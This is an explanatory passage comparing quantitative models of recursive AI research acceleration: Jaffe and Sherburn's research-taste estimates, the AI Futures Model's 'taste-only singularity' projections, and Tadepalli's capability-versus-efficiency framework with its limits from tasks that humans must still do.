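The parameter γ (gamma) is the return to researcher quality. If γ is 0.2, making the AI one point more capable has about the same effect as running 22% more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A γ of 0.16 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration if spending is split evenly between experiments and AI researchers, and 0.21 is enough even if experiments take 95% of the spending.

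The result depends on the assumption that human researchers cost nothing. If a third of the budget still pays them and the rest is split evenly, γ has to exceed 0.31, which is above the estimated range. In this calculation, money spent on people doesn't become more productive when the AI improves.

Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that taste improves as fast in a company's own research as on their eight tasks, although companies run far larger experiments and many at a time. They assume too that γ doesn't already include better choice of experiments. If it did, they would be counting the same benefit twice. They also treat better taste as equivalent to more chips, although TasteVal covers only experiments run one after another. Their estimate of 4.6 points per doubling is uncertain. At the slow end of its interval, 8.8 points, γ would have to be about 0.23 with an evenly split budget.

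Taste has an even larger effect in the AI Futures Model. The model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, chose in August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points. If taste instead doubles every 4.6 points, the share of simulations with such a singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for AI that far exceeds human ability moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

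Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. They also have to assume, for the AI Futures Model, that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as those it measures. Kokotajlo's figure of 8 points lies within the interval around their figure, so TasteVal doesn't contradict his original setting.

### More copies or new abilities

In these calculations, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by the same reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them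 per unit of compute.

Research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that people must still do slow research down. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If people must do half the tasks, an unlimited number of AI copies can raise research output only about sixfold, because at best the whole human staff works on that half. If people must do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If the tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

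Expanding what AI can do has limits too. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 9,000. However many tasks the AI learns, the laboratory's output can't exceed ten times that of the people alone, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. Research can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

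Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, each of which must exceed 1. The compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff has grown 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. The capability return is 3.45, based on the length of programming and research tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. In the model, the efficiency return is the lower one in 80% of simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI work is more likely to hold progress back than the range of tasks AI can do.

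This conclusion depends on METR's tasks resembling a company's research. In Tadepalli's calculation, each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle removes about 60% of the remaining human work. If choosing an agenda or judging evidence stays difficult regardless of task length, people will remain necessary for longer than the calculation suggests. Extra copies may also help less if Trammell is right that only so many researchers can work usefully at once.

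Tadepalli's model doesn't separate more researchers from better ones as clearly as the example of the students suggests. It counts an AI that does a task better as more efficient, because it treats one excellent piece of work as equal to several adequate ones. If an AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, its efficiency would rise on that one task in Tadepalli's model, whereas in the AI Futures Model every experiment would become more valuable. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't include the saving that TasteVal measures or the shortage that Whitfill and Wu looked for.
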